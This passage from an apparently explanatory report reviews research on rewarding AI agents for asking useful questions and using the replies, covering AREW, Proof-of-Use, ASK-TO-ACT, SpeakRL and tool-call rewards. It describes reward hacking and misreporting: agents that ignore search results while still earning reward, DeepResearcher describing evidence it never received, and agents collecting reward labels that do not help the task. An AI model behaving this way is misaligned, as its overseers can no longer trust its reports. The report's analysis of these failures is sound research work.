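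AREW raised the Qwen model's score from 18.33 to 80.33 in the film task with three attributes. It raised Qwen's score in MediQ from 50.50 to 61.25 and Llama's from 63.50 to 70.75. The scores also rose on the harder of two sets of dialogues about faulty devices, from 21.33 to 42.33 for Qwen.

The size of the largest gain is uncertain. When Zou and colleagues reversed 10 per cent of the labels in the film task, the score fell to 40.0, but when they reversed 20 per cent it was 65.0. Reversing half the labels left them with no information, yet the score was still 30.3, well above the 18.33 from ordinary training. This erratic pattern suggests that results vary a great deal between training runs.

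AREW's measured effect on the questions in MediQ also depends on how they are scored. On Zou and colleagues' measure, which is close to what the method trains for, the score for questions rose from 0.222 to 0.539. When GPT-5 graded the questions against a written rubric, the score rose only from 0.275 to 0.335. GPT-5's score for belief tracking rose much more, from 0.355 to 0.666.

The label for belief updates in MediQ comes close to a test of answer use. After an informative reply, the program also computes how the agent would have revised its scores had the reply been "Unknown". It labels the real update good if it is at least as large as this alternative one:

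$$\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|\ \ge\ \|w_t^{\text{unknown}}-w_{t-1}\|$$

This rule compares two replies in the same situation, which few training methods do. But an agent that never changes its scores also passes, because zero is at least as large as zero. When a reply is uninformative, the rule requires the correct answer's lead to stay the same, so this agent passes again. AREW adjusts credit only when an episode contains both good and bad steps, so it would leave this agent's updates unchanged. The rule also does not account for direction, so a large shift towards the wrong diagnosis is labelled good. Requiring a strictly larger change, in the direction the reply supports, would fix both problems.

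Zou and colleagues also tried adding the same labels directly to the reward. With accurate labels in the film task, this worked nearly as well as AREW, scoring 73.67. They then changed 30 per cent of the bad labels to good ones. The agent trained with the direct reward produced 5.94 tokens (words or parts of words) with good labels for every one with a bad label, compared with 1.58 for the agent trained with AREW. But it scored lower, at 23.33 against 30.67, because it had learned to collect good labels that didn't help it finish the task.

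### Searching without using the results

A search engine can answer an agent's questions in place of an oracle or a patient. Deep research agents are language models that answer difficult questions by sending queries to search tools, reading the results and deciding what to look up next. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe a failure in these agents that they call tool-call hacking. It is almost exactly the failure to use answers that this report examines. The agent earns high reward by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct final answers, but its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return.

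The usual training reward allows an agent to ignore its search results, because it combines a score for correct formatting with a score for the final answer. If a model already knows who wrote a novel, it can run a search, ignore the results and still earn both scores. How well an agent can score this way depends on the questions. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, a model without search tools scored 13.5, while Ma and colleagues' best agent scored 45.6 with them. Prior knowledge alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of that agent's success.

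Ma and colleagues replaced the text of search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search the web, continued as if it had found the information it was searching for and said what it would check next. Their own agent noted that the results contained nothing relevant and tried another tool.

They print one shortened example, which stops before the final answer, and write that the contrast holds across queries, but they don't give a rate. The example shows that an agent can describe evidence it never received, so we should be cautious about any transcript in which an agent reports what it found. To learn how often the search results make no difference, researchers would have to blank them out in many episodes and compare the final answers.

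### One favourite tool

Ma and colleagues also treat an agent's coming to rely on very few tools as a sign of tool-call hacking. After they retrained DeepResearcher with a larger set of information sources, 94.6 per cent of its calls were web searches and only 3.2 per cent opened a web page. They suggest that an agent becomes more likely to use a tool that brings reward early in training, and so has few chances to find out whether the others are useful.

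The maze agent may have settled on the green goal in a similar way, but choosing a tool for asking is different from choosing what to ask about. An agent that only searches the web can still send a different query each time and act on every result. A closer equivalent to the maze agent's fixation would be an agent that sent the same query whatever it had to find out. The maze agent also earned a bonus for any question about an object that was present, while DeepResearcher received no special reward for choosing web search.

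Some signs suggest that the agent chose its tools poorly, although heavy use of web search may be sensible because it can help with most factual questions. The search tool returned only titles, addresses and short extracts, so an agent that rarely opened a page missed most of the evidence. The retrained agent also scored lower than the original on five of seven general question sets, despite having more sources. This evidence doesn't show whether the agent used the search results it did get. To find that out, we would still have to change those results.

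### A reward for reacting to evidence

Proof-of-Use, Ma and colleagues' training method, changes the results. Every search result has an ID number. Before each new reasoning step, the agent must say whether the latest results helped and, if so, cite the numbers of the ones it relied on.

One part of the reward checks only that these declarations follow the rules and that the cited numbers exist. An agent could earn it by citing results at random. Another part tests how the declaration responds to a change in the evidence. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent declares the real results helpful, and $q'$ the probability after the program has altered them. The reward is

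$$R=\begin{cases}q-q' & \text{if the agent declared the results helpful}\\ q'-q & \text{if it declared them unhelpful}\end{cases}$$

In the first case, the program replaces the cited results with text on an unrelated topic. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns a reward of 0.7. In the second case, the program replaces one result with an invented passage that looks relevant, and the agent earns a higher reward if the probability rises.

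This builds an answer-replacement test into training, and an agent whose declarations ignore the results earns no reward from it. But the test covers only the declaration, so an agent could learn to recognise whether a text is on the right topic, declare it helpful and then answer from memory. Because the replacement text is on a different topic, the agent can also pass by matching keywords, without reading the result's content. This training may even teach it to accept passages that look relevant but are false.

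Another part of the reward is meant to connect the evidence to the final answer. A judge model scores how well the cited results support the answer, and training gradually shifts the emphasis from this score to correctness. However, an agent that already knows the answer can get full marks from the judge by finding a document that agrees with it, so a high score doesn't show that the answer depended on the evidence.

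With all these parts together, the agent did better than its rivals on most tests. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a judge model marked 78.0 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 67.4 per cent for the retrained DeepResearcher. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool, the agent's score on BioASQ fell only from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Some of the agent's advantage may come from its initial training on examples written by GPT-5, although that training alone gave much poorer results.

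### Rewarding useful questions

Other designers reward the question itself. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot on a task called ASK-TO-ACT. A user asks for "the cup" in a home with several, and the robot can ask yes-no questions about colour, size or location. A language model with full knowledge of the scene works out in advance which sequences of questions would identify the right cup.

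The robot earns a reward of 10 for completing the task, 2.5 for each intermediate goal and a total of up to 1 for useful questions. It loses 0.05 for each question over its allowance and 0.01 per step. If two questions are enough, each useful one earns 0.5 and any after that earn nothing. Unlike the maze agent, the robot therefore can't keep collecting reward for a safe question.

This question reward doesn't depend on what the robot does after the reply, so an agent that ignored every answer could still earn it. The evidence that the robot uses the answers comes from its success at the task. In unfamiliar homes, it completed 89.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 33.7 per cent for a version trained without the ability to ask and 37.3 per cent for a program that picked one of the candidate objects at random and then moved it perfectly. Nothing in the scene reveals which cup the user wants,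 so a robot that succeeds this often must be using the answers to choose. Ramrakhya and colleagues report no trials with false answers, but such trials are less necessary in a task like this.

Their experiments also include an agent that asked many questions and gained little. Trained with rewards for intermediate goals but not for useful questions, the robot asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed and completed 34.9 per cent of tasks, no better than picking at random. However, most of the surplus questions came in episodes that failed. The robot's efficiency score, which is zero for failures and falls with each missing or unnecessary question, averaged 30.7, so at least three-quarters of its successes must have involved exactly the right number of useful questions and no others. The robot may have acted correctly after a "yes" and got stuck after a "no", which would count as using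 the answers despite the poor results.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to help users with tasks such as booking a restaurant, but gave it no reward for completing them. The model earned one reward for marking its reasoning and its question in the required format, and another for the quality of the question. A judge model scored the question on whether it was relevant, clear and specific, followed from the conversation and moved the task forward.

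The model earns this reward for a question before the user replies, so the reward can't teach it to use the reply. Yet its success rate on MultiWOZ 2.4, a collection of such tasks, rose from 25.63 to 46.17 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much larger commercial model, scored 44.08 per cent. The improvement probably came because the original model could already act on a clear reply and mainly needed to ask for one. If so, the language model started with an ability that the maze agent lacked.

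Another possible explanation is that the model became more familiar with this kind of booking, since Acikgoz and colleagues built their 25,000 training conversations from MultiWOZ dialogues. An experimenter could test the two explanations by having the simulated user answer every clarifying question with "I don't know". If most of the gain disappeared, it had come from the replies.

### Rewarding the right evidence

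Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, reward both what an agent looks for and what it reports finding. Their agent answers questions about images and can enlarge part of an image, search for similar images or search for text. For each training question, a stronger model lists the necessary steps. Each step has a goal, a suitable tool and the information the agent should obtain. A judge model then checks whether the agent's reasoning before a call aims at one of these goals, and whether its reasoning afterwards states the required information. With $N$ necessary steps, the reward is

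$$R=\frac{1}{N}\Big[(1-\lambda_g)H_{\text{info}}+\lambda_g\,(H_{\text{goal}}-M)-\lambda_d D\Big]$$

$H_{\text{info}}$ counts the pieces of information the agent stated, and $H_{\text{goal}}$ counts the goals it aimed at. $M$ counts calls that matched no goal, $D$ counts repeated calls for the same goal, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. The agent also earns rewards for the final answer and for correct formatting.

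When Long and colleagues rewarded only the aim, removing the reward for stating information and the penalty for repeats, the agent made 5.36 calls per question and averaged 34.58 per cent on the tasks that required searching. With the full reward, it made 1.55 calls and averaged 59.44 per cent. An agent can evidently learn to make calls that look purposeful without getting much from them.

The full reward seems to have improved efficiency more than accuracy. An agent rewarded only for final answers and formatting averaged 69.63 per cent over all the tests, compared with 69.69 per cent for the agent with the full reward, but made twice as many calls. This suggests that the extra calls were mostly unnecessary, although the comparison is rough because the two agents did not train on the same examples.

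A judge model rated 78.8 per cent of the final agent's calls as both necessary and used, compared with 69.0 per cent for its strongest rival. People who checked 100 of these judgements agreed with 97, so its judgements closely match people's, but both are based on what the agent wrote. An agent that already knew the year a bridge opened could search for the year, state it and receive credit for using the result. The original model averaged 24.40 per cent on the search tasks without tools, and the trained agent averaged 60.55 per cent with them, which suggests that the agent does not usually know the answer before it searches.

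An experimenter could test a particular call by editing the search result to give a different year. An agent that relies on the result should state the new year and change its final answer to match, unless it has good reason to distrust the source. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with altered results, but they changed the topic rather than the fact, and they checked the agent's verdict rather than its answer.

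Zou, Ma, Ramrakhya, Long and their colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), much smaller than the leading commercial models. These models' failure rates may not carry over to the larger systems. But editing a search result requires no access to a model's inner workings, so researchers could run the same test on any agent whose search tool they control.
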